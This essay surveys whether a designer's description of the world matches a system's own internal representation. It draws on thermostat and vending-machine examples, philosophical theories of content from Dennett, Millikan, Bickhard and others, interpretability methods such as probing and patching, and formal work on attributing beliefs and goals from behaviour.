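# Whether a Designer's Description of the World Matches the System's Own Representation

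## The two descriptions and what it would mean for them to match

Anyone who builds or studies a system that acts on its surroundings has to describe those surroundings. A roboticist describes corridors and doors, a biologist food and predators, and a machine-learning researcher the objects in a picture. The robot, the animal and the neural network have internal states that vary with the surroundings and steer behaviour, and people often assume that these states divide up the world the way the description does. Researchers in philosophy, robotics, neuroscience and machine learning all face the question of when that assumption holds and how to find out. The computer scientist William Clancey called it the frame of reference problem.

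The question of whether a designer's description matches the system's own representation arises even with a household thermostat. An owner who hears the boiler start on a mild afternoon might say that the thermostat "thinks the room is cold". Manufacturers talk this way too. In a 1983 draft article, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and turn the blanket down, leaving the bed cold.

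The world, the designer's description of it and the system's own representation are three different things. In the blanket example, the world is a cool bedroom where the control has grown warm on top of a radiator. The designer's description is the set of objects, properties and events that a designer, analyst or experimenter uses to state what the system's world contains. The manufacturer's description includes a room that can be hot or cold. The system's own representation consists of the distinctions that its internal states make and that its behaviour depends on. In the blanket control, this amounts to a sensor whose state follows its own temperature and a switch that follows the sensor.

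The control on the radiator is mistaken if its state is about the room. If its state is about the air touching the sensor, the control is correct, and whoever assumed that this air would be as warm as the room made the mistake. The physical facts are the same on both readings, but the content of the state differs. Content is what the state is about, and so determines what would make it correct or mistaken. The two readings also assume different ontologies, an ontology being the set of things and properties that a description or model treats as existing. The first reading's ontology includes a room, while the second reading needs only a patch of air.

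Two more terms recur in this subject. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by someone who attributes beliefs and goals to it. He called this strategy the intentional stance. A thermostat barely qualifies as an intentional system. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the unknown bias of a die in a model of its rolls. The temperature of the room would be another latent variable for the blanket control, if the control had any state that represented it.

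There is a decent argument for expecting a match in anything that somebody designed. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. One of his reasons for describing machines this way was that the ascribed beliefs and goals are likely to be close to the structure the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to trace. But he also denied that the thermostat needs to understand the concept "too cold". The internal structure of that sentence, he wrote, "is a part of our language, not its". Dennett went further and argued that the thermostat's internal organisation doesn't determine what its beliefs are about. With other inputs and outputs, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its organisation supports at most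 a belief that "the A is too F or G". If the match is this limited in a device whose designer chose every part, there is even less reason to presume one in an animal or a trained network, where no designer placed the variables by hand.

### Three kinds of match

Two models of the world can match in three senses. In the weakest sense, they predict the same observations. In a stronger sense, they are translatable, so someone who knows the values of one model's variables can compute the values of the other's. In the strongest sense, they divide the world into the same variables.

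Two models can make the same predictions without one translating into the other. Consider a room with two sensors, one by the window and one by the door, each of which reports "warm" or "cold". Over several months, each reports "warm" half the time, and the two agree nine times in ten. The designer explains this with a single latent variable, the state of the room, which is either warm or cold. Each sensor independently gets it wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time, so the two agree in 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90 of cases. The system's model uses a different latent variable, the air at the window. The window sensor reports that air without error, and the door sensor agrees with it nine times in ten. Both models predict two "warm" readings 45 per cent of the time, two "cold" readings 45 per cent of the time, and each of the mixed results 5 per cent of the time, so no number of readings from these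 two sensors could favour one model over the other. Yet nobody can compute the state of the room from the air at the window, because when the window sensor reads "warm", the designer's room is still cold in about one case in twenty.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin from this same situation, in which two agents have identical expectations about what they will observe but may have quite different latent variables behind those expectations. They trace the worry to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that models with radically different internal structures can make the same testable predictions. The example here is less contrived than it may look, because one of the observations can always serve as the latent variable, as the window reading does.

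Suppose the sensors now report degrees. The designer keeps track of the temperature at the window, w, and at the door, d. The system keeps track of the average, m = (w + d)/2, and the difference, g = w − d. Each description can easily be translated into the other, since w = m + g/2 and d = m − g/2, but they divide the situation into different variables. If someone opens the door and d falls by four degrees while w stays the same, one variable changes in the designer's model, but two change in the system's model, because m falls by two and g rises by four. An engineer looking inside the system for a single state that represents the door's temperature would not find one. McCarthy made a related point about "what if" questions. He wrote that changing one component of a situation and leaving the rest alone would be straightforward if the world came in separate components, but that this structure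 usually exists only in certain approximate models.

If the system had tracked w and d themselves, the two models would draw the same distinctions, even if one of them used Fahrenheit. Models that differ only in labels or scale still match, just as the English and French translations of Newton's *Principia* present the same physical theory (Weatherall 2018, *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*).

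Philosophers of physics have argued for decades about how closely two theories must match to count as equivalent. Weatherall's review calls agreement in predictions "empirical equivalence" and treats it as a weak relation. Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, arguably makes the same predictions as standard quantum theory, but few people regard them as one theory because they differ over the laws and over what properties objects have. In the 1970s Clark Glymour and Quine proposed a stricter test, in which each assertion of one theory must translate systematically into an assertion of the other, and back, with truth preserved. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) reports that Glymour explicitly called his criterion necessary but not sufficient for full equivalence.

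When two models agree in their predictions, they agree about some particular set of observations. The two models of the warm-or-cold room may make different predictions as soon as someone installs a third sensor. Agreement in predictions is enough for an owner who only wants to know when the boiler will start, but someone who plans to alter an internal state needs to know which variables the system contains. Some philosophers, mostly in the first two thirds of the twentieth century, held that a theory is only a tool for prediction, or that only its testable claims mean anything. On either view, two theories that agree on every prediction agree on everything. John Norton has argued more recently that if truly no observation could separate two theories, they would have to be so closely related that one should probably call them equivalent, or else prefer one because the other has superfluous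 structure.

Machine-learning researchers draw a similar distinction. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional similarity, which compares the outputs of two networks, from representational similarity, which compares the activations of their intermediate layers. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call representations equivalent when an invertible linear transformation connects them. The average-and-difference model and the window-and-door model meet this definition, so two representations can be equivalent, in the sense that each can be translated into the other, without drawing the same distinctions.

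### How two descriptions come apart

Descriptions of the same world can differ in their choice of variables, as with m and g, and in how fine-grained they are. McCarthy considered replacing his thermostat's three coarse beliefs with two finer ones, one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be. He found it unclear which set was better, though he would want the finer one for thinking about errors in the thermometer. He also noted that a description can be too fine to be useful, since a program that could describe fluids only by the positions and velocities of their molecules could not handle the information actually available about a cup of hot coffee. When two descriptions differ only in grain, we can translate the finer into the coarser but not the reverse. We can work out "too cold" from the temperature and the setting, but we can't recover the temperature from "too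 cold".

Descriptions also leave things out. McCarthy credits his thermostat with no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. Such omissions can mislead a repairer. When the upstairs of his own house grew too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat was mistaken about the room or the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken, because the fault was a stuck valve. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, and the system had no state to represent a failed command. The designer's description can also be incomplete, when behaviour depends on something the designer never listed, such as a radiator beneath the control.

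The two descriptions can also differ in point of view, which is easier to overlook. An architect's plan gives the bedroom a fixed location, by floor and compass direction. The thermostat's state is about whatever place the thermostat is in, so if the owner carries it to the kitchen, the same state is about the kitchen. Dennett explains that a thermostat's state is about one particular boiler because somebody attached the thermostat to that boiler. Likewise, a robot's state may register an obstacle as ahead of the robot, while its designer thinks of the obstacle in map coordinates.

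Finally, either description may simply be wrong. Error is harder to establish than the other differences because a state can be wrong only if it has content. An apparent mistake by the system may instead be a difference in variables, grain, scope or viewpoint that the observer has not noticed. The blanket control on its radiator could be either.

### What an outsider can decode and what the system uses

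A thermostat might store the past day's temperatures for its display but use only the latest reading to control the boiler. An outsider could estimate the time of sunrise from the stored readings, but erasing them would not affect the boiler. The time of sunrise is decodable from the thermostat's states even though the thermostat does not use it.

Researchers look for decodable properties with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a system's internal states. In the usual version, which *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes, the probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on the activity of one layer of a neural network, and the researcher measures how accurate its predictions are. To find out whether the system uses the property, researchers need to change an internal state and see whether behaviour changes as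 the proposed reading predicts. They may delete a state (ablation), replace it with one recorded under a different input (patching), or push it in a chosen direction (steering).

The two methods differ in principle. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) holds that probes are fundamentally unable to measure causal properties because they measure a refined kind of correlation. Showing that a state also correlates with behaviour does not establish that it causes the behaviour. As *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains, a state may carry information about both a stimulus and the response to it without playing any part in producing the response.

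Some philosophers and interpretability researchers call a state a "representation" only if it carries information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out these three conditions for neural activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that a trained network often fits a simple algorithm only after the analyst has translated its activity, for instance by rotating it into new coordinates. The state that represents a property may therefore be quite abstract and not correspond to any single unit.

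Other researchers use the word more freely, which causes much of the apparent disagreement. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort existing usage into three levels.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. This is the common usage in machine learning, and it is broad enough that a heart rate represents excitement. It also gives no way to identify a misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, but their visual states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's.

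Level 2 requires information that is useful to the system, in a format the system could use, or both. Information can meet one requirement without the other. An object's identity matters to an animal, but the signals leaving its retina contain that information in a form that needs much further processing. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to decode from a rat's brain activity but irrelevant to finding the way out. Most probing belongs at Level 2, assuming the next stage of the system could extract whatever a linear decoder can.

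Level 3 requires that the state is actually used, meaning that it has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour. Baker and colleagues insist that Level 3 is not simply a better version of Level 2. It misses, for example, the stored state of someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound without knowing its meaning. That state does little now but may matter a great deal once the person learns the language. Baker and colleagues also point out that "use" presupposes a user, which may be part of the system, the whole system or somebody outside it. The user of the thermostat's stored temperatures is the owner, who reads them on the display.

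### What each kind of evidence can show

Knowing how a system was built indicates which variables the designer meant to include. It cannot establish that the system's behaviour depends only on those variables, and such knowledge is mostly unavailable for a trained network or an animal.

Behaviour is direct evidence of whether the two descriptions agree in their predictions. Well-chosen tests can also show which quantity the behaviour depends on. If a tester warms the sensor with a hairdryer in a cold room and the boiler stops, its behaviour depends on the sensor's temperature and not on the room's. The test works because it separates two quantities that normally vary together, and a tester who has not thought of the second quantity will not run it. Mathematical argument is used to establish the conditions under which agreement in predictions would guarantee translatability. Its conclusions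 apply to a real system only to the extent that the system meets those conditions.

A successful probe is evidence of translatability in one direction, since it shows that the designer's variable can be computed from the system's states. It is weaker evidence than it seems that the system draws the same distinctions as the designer, because the researcher chose the variable and would get an accurate probe for d even from a system that tracks only m and g. Baker and colleagues make the general point that results at Level 2 depend on the investigator's assumptions about the system's tasks and about what it can decode. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in another format.

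Interventions come closest to showing the strongest kind of match, though an effect on behaviour proves little by itself. Cutting a thermostat's power cable stops the heating, but the cable doesn't represent temperature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. The rest of the system may also compensate for the damage or be disrupted by it, and the result can depend on how the researcher disturbs the state and measures behaviour. The paper recommends stating beforehand what operation the component supposedly performs, and deriving from that which later quantities should change, when, and which should stay roughly the same. In the room with two sensors, a researcher would alter the supposed door-temperature state and check that every response to the door changes while every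 response to the window stays the same.

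## Philosophical arguments about what fixes a system's content

An engineer who has found the internal state that responds to the door's temperature can still ask whether that state is about the door, the air beside it or the sensor. Experiments show which physical changes the state responds to, but they may not settle what it is about, just as the physical facts did not settle this for the blanket control. Philosophers have given four main answers to what makes one reading correct: an observer's best interpretation, the purposes of makers and users, a history of selection or learning, or the system's own ability to detect that something has gone wrong.

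### A vending machine moves to Panama

An example from Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) shows how these answers differ. An American soft-drink machine has a device that tests coins. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device goes into an accepting state, called Q. Metal slugs of a certain kind, K, also produce Q, and the device occasionally rejects a genuine quarter. Engineers could build a more discriminating sensor, but it would not be worth the cost while slugs of kind K are rare.

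Now someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. US mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from quarters, though people can by their design and lettering. The machine therefore still accepts the same coins as before. But its Panamanian owner wants quarter-balboas, so the US quarter is now a kind of slug, as the quarter-balboa was in the United States. The question is whether Q is still about the same thing, given that nothing inside the machine has changed.

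### Content as the best interpretation

Dennett holds that any intentional system really has beliefs. He contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behavior from its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, but if the clock were full of liquid helium, they would need the physical stance. The intentional stance is for cases where the design is also too complicated or too little known to use.

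The predictor first treats the system as a rational agent and lists the beliefs that such an agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to attribute belief in every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience so far. The predictor then lists the desires the agent ought to have. For people, these start with survival, food, comfort and the like, and extend to whatever the person believes is a means to them. Finally, the predictor works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires should do, and predicts that the system will do it. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes that assumption as the system falls short. False beliefs need a special explanation, usually one that rests on true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool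 correctly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

This procedure lets the predictor choose the vocabulary. Dennett also warns that words make beliefs and desires look more exact than they are, because speakers often have to say something more specific than what they had in mind. In his example, a diner asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses information theory to answer the worry that attribution may be arbitrary if the predictor chooses the words. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item record, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. He illustrates this with frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, and each frame has a different amount of random noise added. Sending a frame dot by dot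 takes 900 bits. When the noise is light, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this method saves nothing.

Dennett applies the same test to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, these cells could form a universal computer that plays chess. One estimate for a self-reproducing version is about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move by updating every cell through a few hundred thousand generations, or could treat it as a chess player and look for White's best move. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machinery, but it saves a vast amount of work. Astrology fails the test because, as Dennett remarks, nobody has ever got rich by betting on its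 patterns.

A description can pass this test without matching anything inside the system. The program behind Dennett's first set of striped frames contained the regular stripes. He made a second set by scattering black dots loosely around five positions, then repeatedly choosing a few neighbouring dots at random and giving them all the majority colour. Fairly sharp stripes emerged, although no step specified a sharp edge. The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs resemble the first set, and that sentence-like structures in the brain produce the pattern that observers see. Dennett thinks the second set is a better model of beliefs. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021) discusses Dennett's best-known example, a chess program that "thinks" it should get its queen out early, although its code contains no such instruction.

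Several interpretations may also pass the test at once. Quine argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers do and still conflict, with no further fact to decide between them. Donald Davidson extended the point to radical interpretation, in which an interpreter works out a stranger's beliefs and the meanings of their words together. He thought this was harmless, and suggested that two successful interpretations are like temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same facts in different numbers. If the analogy holds, rival interpretations always draw the same distinctions.

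Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do. In a hundred bets, both are right 80 times, both are wrong 4 times, and each wins 8 of the remaining 16, so each is right 88 per cent of the time. If nothing distinguishes the cases Brown wins from those Jones wins, neither can use the other's successes to improve. They may still disagree about a life-and-death decision, and the loser can dismiss the error as noise, as both have done with smaller failures. Dennett concludes that both interpretations capture real patterns, even though their predictions differ, and that there need be no deeper fact about which one describes Ella's real beliefs.

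McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He argued that this can be worth doing even when the program's complete listing is available. The program's current state may be hidden, and a simulation of the program in its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. A finite number of simulations also can't establish a general statement about what the program does.

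Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. McCarthy doubted that one definition of B could work for all machines, so he gave criteria for judging any proposed definition. The ascribed beliefs should include the obvious consequences of some of the others, change in a reasonable way as observations come in, and be as consistent as possible. Together with the ascribed goals, they should make the machine's behaviour fairly rational. If two definitions account for the same behaviour and changes of state, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better, so stones are ascribed none. A belief counts as the machine's if every reasonably good B includes it.

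McCarthy expected the criteria to allow few rival interpretations. He compared the interpreter to a codebreaker, who can rarely prove that a solution is unique but almost never finds a second one unless the message is very short. In a letter to Dennett about the vending machine and similar cases, McCarthy (1986) called such examples misleading because they are rare and arise only when a problem has some symmetry. He wrote that reasonably elaborate robots will admit only one intentional interpretation.

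The analogy to codebreaking is somewhat apt, since a robot's behaviour over a year is like a very long message. But a codebreaker usually knows what language the original was in. McCarthy's interpreter chooses the language of the sentences p for convenience, without assuming that the machine represents any of them. Even if no other interpretation in that language is as good as the best one, it might only approximate the distinctions the machine makes.

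Dennett thinks the meaning of Q, the state the vending machine enters when it accepts a coin, depends on how people use the machine, and that there is nothing further to discover. In the United States, the useful reading of Q is "US quarter here", so accepting a slug or a quarter-balboa is an error. Once Panamanians rely on the machine to take quarter-balboas, the useful reading is "quarter-balboa here", and accepting a slug or a US quarter is an error. The first quarter-balboa accepted after the move is a less clear case. If the local drinks franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, Dennett counts that acceptance as correct. If the machine arrived by mistake, the acceptance means nothing, though it may acquire a meaning as soon as somebody sees a use for it.

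### Content on loan from makers and users

Philosophers use the word intentionality for aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Dennett and Haugeland explain that an encyclopedia's intentionality is derived, since the book is about things only because people made it for their own use. This remains true if someone loads the text into a computer that answers typed questions. The computer is still a tool whose answers get their meaning from people, even if naive users might think they are communicating with somebody. Those who draw this distinction usually add that people's own thoughts have original intentionality, which does not derive from anything else.

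The philosopher John Searle applies the distinction to every computer. In a passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls McCarthy's claim about thermostats his favourite among the exaggerated claims about computers. In his Chinese room argument, someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces answers that satisfy Chinese readers outside the room. Searle argues that this person still doesn't understand Chinese, and that following the same rules wouldn't make a computer understand it either.

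On a view like Searle's, one can say that Q means "US quarter" in the United States and "quarter-balboa" in Panama, and count errors accordingly, but this only describes the owners' purposes. Strictly, on this view, Q isn't about a coin in either country, and the machine never makes a mistake. Saul Kripke similarly wrote that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended and is not a property of the machine as a physical object.

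If all of a machine's content comes from the people who make and use it, the machine has no representation of its own to compare with the designer's. Part of the original question remains, because the American owner can still find out that quarter-balboas trigger Q, and Searle can accept this as a fact about the mechanism. The people who give the machine its content may also have different purposes, as when a manufacturer builds a quarter detector and a buyer uses it to detect something else, and someone then has to decide whose purpose determines the content.

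### Content from a history of selection or learning

According to a third approach, teleosemantics, a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because past selection or learning favoured it for doing that job. This allows for error, because things can fail to perform their functions. Millikan points out that the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer shows how the makers meant the dryer to work, and is most useful when the dryer has stopped working that way.

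Millikan argues that the intentional stance depends on a creature's history. An interpreter who sees a little sensible behaviour expects more of it, but it isn't obvious why a small sample should be a guide to the rest. Suppose the visible corner of a sheet of paper has ink marks resembling the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. Nobody could sensibly infer that the rest of the sheet resembles the rest of Stockholm without supposing that somebody had drawn a map. In the same way, Millikan thinks, a creature's sensible behaviour supports predictions only because natural selection, or something natural selection designed, has shaped the creature to behave sensibly.

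She also uses history to answer Quine, Davidson and Dennett. The evidence about what selection favoured may be poor even when the facts are definite. She grants that the facts are sometimes indefinite too. The peacock's tail is an awkward compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and a sense organ under similar pressures might carry a signal that is ambiguous between two kinds of information. Content can also be vague, as in the dispute over whether a frog's visual signal is about flies or about food. But she holds that these problems do not spread to the creature's other states, as they would if the meaning of each belief depended on the meanings of many others. Some states that influence behaviour may have no content at all.

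For an artefact, the relevant history includes people's reasons for choosing it. If a Panamanian company picks the vending machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the company gives Q a new function, and Q is then an error when a US quarter triggers it. Dennett says he and Millikan agree about this case. A machine that arrives by accident is more awkward for a historical view. Its only history is as a detector of US quarters, so it would seem to make an error with every quarter-balboa until somebody decides to keep it for detecting them. In biology, Millikan regards any uncertainty during such a change of function as temporary and uninteresting, since a trait in transition is typically under selection for both jobs.

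Fred Dretske gave learning the central role in fixing content. A doorbell's ring normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. A ring caused by a short circuit does not indicate this, though it is still supposed to. People give doorbells and vending machines such functions, and Dretske agreed with Searle that the resulting content is borrowed. But he thought that an animal's learning could give an internal state a function that did not depend on anyone's purposes. He allowed that a machine might get original content in this way too. He told Dennett that people could create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it at the moment of creation.

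Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning and can't be wrong, and the period afterwards, when it can. He argued that any such line would be arbitrary because nothing marks the end of learning. The account also gives no content to innate states. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are innate beliefs. Dennett replied that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its function, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same.

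### Whether human minds are an exception

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the vending machine's content is derived. Dennett uses the example to argue that human content is no different in kind. He imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. With nobody awake to give orders, the robot must find its own energy, make its own plans, form alliances with other robots and report on its own internal states. Some of its projects may harm the sleeper. Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived content must say the same of this robot. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people in much the same terms, as survival machines that evolution has designed to preserve their genes. If the robot's content is derived because it was built to serve the sleeper, human content should be derived too.

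Dennett concludes that people have no special authority over what their thoughts mean, because the meaning of a state can change, as Q's did, while everything inside the system stays the same. He also concludes that when two accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right.

Fodor thought the vending machine irrelevant because its content is derived. Defenders of original intentionality hold that in a human case there is always a further fact about what a mental state represents. Suppose that Jones, without knowing it, has travelled to a planet where the animals that look exactly like horses belong to a different species. These defenders insist that when he sees one, he either wrongly believes that it is a horse or has a new and correct belief about the other species, though it may be very hard to find out which. Kripke, in discussing Wittgenstein,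 voices one reason for thinking so, which is that people seem to know directly that they mean addition by "plus", without forming a hypothesis about it. Tyler Burge appeals instead to the success of psychology, which describes mental states by their content, and sees no good reason to call that content a mere convenience.

Fodor also tried to identify the further fact without mentioning purposes. Mark Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* explains the proposal with a mental symbol for cows that a horse sometimes triggers on a dark night. Horses would not trigger the symbol if cows didn't, but cows would trigger it even if horses never did. This one-way dependence is meant to explain why the symbol is about cows and why the horse is an error. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics one of the body's signalling molecules. The poison can trigger activity in a cell only because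 the natural molecule can. This dependence also runs one way, but the activity doesn't represent anything for the cell.

Dennett's argument also has a weak point, because the sleeper has purposes to give the robot, but genes and natural selection have none to give us. Human content therefore can't be derived in quite the same sense. Dennett replies that selection can favour a structure for one of its effects over another, as it favoured hearts for circulating blood and not for their rhythm. Millikan also traces content to natural selection, but she rejects his second conclusion, arguing that if the history is definite, the content can be too, even when nobody can reconstruct that history.

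### Error that the system itself can detect

Bickhard thinks that accounts based on history leave out whether the system itself can detect its errors. A biologist can compare an animal's present state with the history of its species and judge the state mistaken, but the animal can't. For Bickhard, a state represents something for a system only if the system could detect that the state was wrong. Otherwise only an observer could identify the error, and the system could not use it to correct itself or to learn.

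In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard argues that the problem of explaining a system's content comes from treating representations as codes. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S because people who already understood "S" defined them that way. A code can get its content from another code, but this chain must end, and the last code has no other code to get its content from. Correlation with something in the world doesn't fix a state's content either, because an internal state that correlates with a table also correlates with light patterns, the table's manufacture and events all the way back to the Big Bang. An observer selects one of these correlations and attributes it to the system. By this argument, a successful probe would show what a network's state can represent to a researcher, but not what it represents to the network.

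Bickhard's alternative, interactivism, begins with action. A system that can do several things needs an internal indication of which actions are available and how each is likely to turn out. To avoid presupposing representation, he makes the expected outcome one of the system's own internal states. A program can do this with two pointers, one to a routine and one to the state in which the routine should end. If the routine ends in some other state, the system detects an error without inspecting the world from outside. The indication implicitly represents the properties that the surroundings must have for the routine to end as expected. On this account, a child represents a toy block as a stable set of possible interactions, such as looking, throwing and chewing, each of which indicates that the others are available.

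Since errors are failures of function, Bickhard also needs an account of function that doesn't depend on history. He proposes that a process serves a function if it helps the system continue to exist. For example, a flame produces the heat that keeps it burning, and in normal conditions it also draws in fresh oxygen. This would be true whatever the flame's history.

Bickhard's test implies that Q represents nothing for the vending machine in either country, because the machine accepts a coin and releases a drink but cannot detect that the coin was wrong. Suppose an engineer adds a switch in the coin box and a fault state that the machine enters if an accepted coin fails to trip the switch. The machine can now detect one kind of error, so Q might have the content "accepting this will trip the switch". US quarters and quarter-balboas trip the switch equally well, so moving the machine to Panama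 makes no difference. To represent anything closer to the owner's distinction, the machine would need to detect a later consequence that differs between the two coins, such as a bank refusing one of them.

Millikan's distinction between facts and evidence poses a difficulty for Bickhard. People can hold false beliefs all their lives with no way of finding out, yet those beliefs still seem to be about something. Bickhard requires only that error be potentially detectable, but it is unclear what counts as potentially detectable. A failed interaction also shows only that at least one of the system's presuppositions was false, not which one. Bickhard accepts that interactive representations do not uniquely specify what they represent, and regards this as a strength.

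### Whether a mismatch is possible and who could discover it

Supporters of all four views can accept the test results, which show that Q responds to physical properties the two coins share and not to the designs people use to tell them apart. An engineer who only wants to know which coins will trigger Q doesn't need to choose between the views. The choice matters when someone wants to say that the machine was mistaken, or that its states are about something other than what the designer supposed.

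| What fixes content | Which coins are errors in Panama | Can the designer be wrong about the system's content? | Who could discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best interpretation | US quarters and slugs, once people use the machine for quarter-balboas | Yes, if another interpretation predicts clearly better. If two do equally well, neither need be wrong. | Anyone who compares the predictions with behaviour |
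| The purposes of makers and users | US quarters and slugs, but only relative to the owner's purposes | No, because the machine has no content of its own. The mechanism can still fail to serve the purpose. | Makers and users, by testing the mechanism |
| Selection or learning | US quarters and slugs, if someone chose the machine for quarter-balboas; otherwise, apparently, quarter-balboas and slugs | Yes, if the designer has misjudged what the history favoured | Someone who studies the history; the system need not be able to |
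| Error that the system can detect | None, in the standard machine | Yes, whenever the designer's categories differ from the outcomes that the system can check | The system can detect a failed expectation, but an outside investigator would have to compare its expectations with the designer's description |

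## What behaviour can show about beliefs and goals

On Dennett's view, anyone can check a description of a system's beliefs and goals by comparing what the description predicts with what the system does. In practice, an observer sees only some of the system's behaviour. We begin with an imaginary observer who has a complete record of it, because if this observer can't settle a question, nobody can settle it by watching.

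McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe such an observer mathematically. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built for an unknown purpose. The robot has finite sets of possible sensor readings and actions, and time passes in steps. The theorist knows the robot's policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of readings and actions. Unlike a recording of the robot's behaviour, the policy covers situations the robot will never meet. It contains nothing about the robot's internal states.

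To attribute beliefs and a goal to a robot, the theorist describes an imaginary world that responds to the robot's actions with sensor readings. At each step, this world may also produce a success signal, which the robot can't observe. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment. The way the world responds to actions represents the robot's beliefs, and the success signal represents its goal. The goal is always to succeed at least once, so further successes make no difference.

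Let S(π, ε) be the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in teleo-environment ε. The theorist may attribute ε to the robot if the robot's policy π is optimal in ε, meaning that S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′. This test doesn't depend on the robot's real surroundings, so the theorist may treat the robot as perfectly rational in a world quite unlike the real one.

### A device that always turns left

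Suppose a device always turns left in a T-shaped corridor with food in one of its two arms. A theorist could say that the device wants food and believes, with probability 0.8, that the food is on the left. Turning left is then optimal, because it succeeds with probability 0.8 and turning right with probability 0.2. But the theorist could also say that the device wants to avoid food and believes, with probability 0.8, that the food is on the right. Turning left is still optimal, with the same probabilities of success, because it now succeeds whenever the food is on the right.

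These attributions differ on where the device thinks the food is and whether it wants the food, yet they predict the same behaviour. The behaviour doesn't fix the probability at 0.8 either, since any probability above 0.5 would make turning left optimal. A sense of smell would not remove the ambiguity. If the device turned towards the smell of food, it might want food and treat the smell as a sign of food, or want to avoid food and treat the smell as a sign that the arm is empty. A teleo-environment doesn't have to work like our world, so the second reading is possible, even if it sounds perverse given what we know about smells.

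McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. In a world where success is certain whatever anyone does, all policies are equally good, so even a stone behaves optimally. Unlike McCarthy's criteria, this test doesn't exclude stones. Other attributions are less trivial. For example, a device that tosses a coin at the junction acts optimally if it wants food and believes the two arms are equally likely to contain it.

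The coin-tossing attribution allows the behaviour but doesn't predict it, because turning left every time would do just as well. The first attribution to the left-turning device does predict its behaviour, because turning left is the only optimal policy given those beliefs and that goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a companion paper by the same three researchers, proves that a policy can be specified in this way if and only if it is deterministic.

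A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. If that average equals the highest possible chance, every policy in the mixture must reach it, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one. For a deterministic policy, the theorist can always describe a world in which the first departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. The behaviour then follows from the attribution, but this doesn't establish that the attribution is true.

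Decision theorists had earlier shown how to derive beliefs and desires from a person's preferences. Their rival answers differ only by fairly simple transformations, much like Fahrenheit and Celsius in Davidson's comparison. McGregor and colleagues note that rival teleo-environments can differ greatly in character, as with the food-seeker and the food-avoider. They also think their results challenge any attempt to distinguish agents from other systems by behaviour alone, since every policy is optimal for something.

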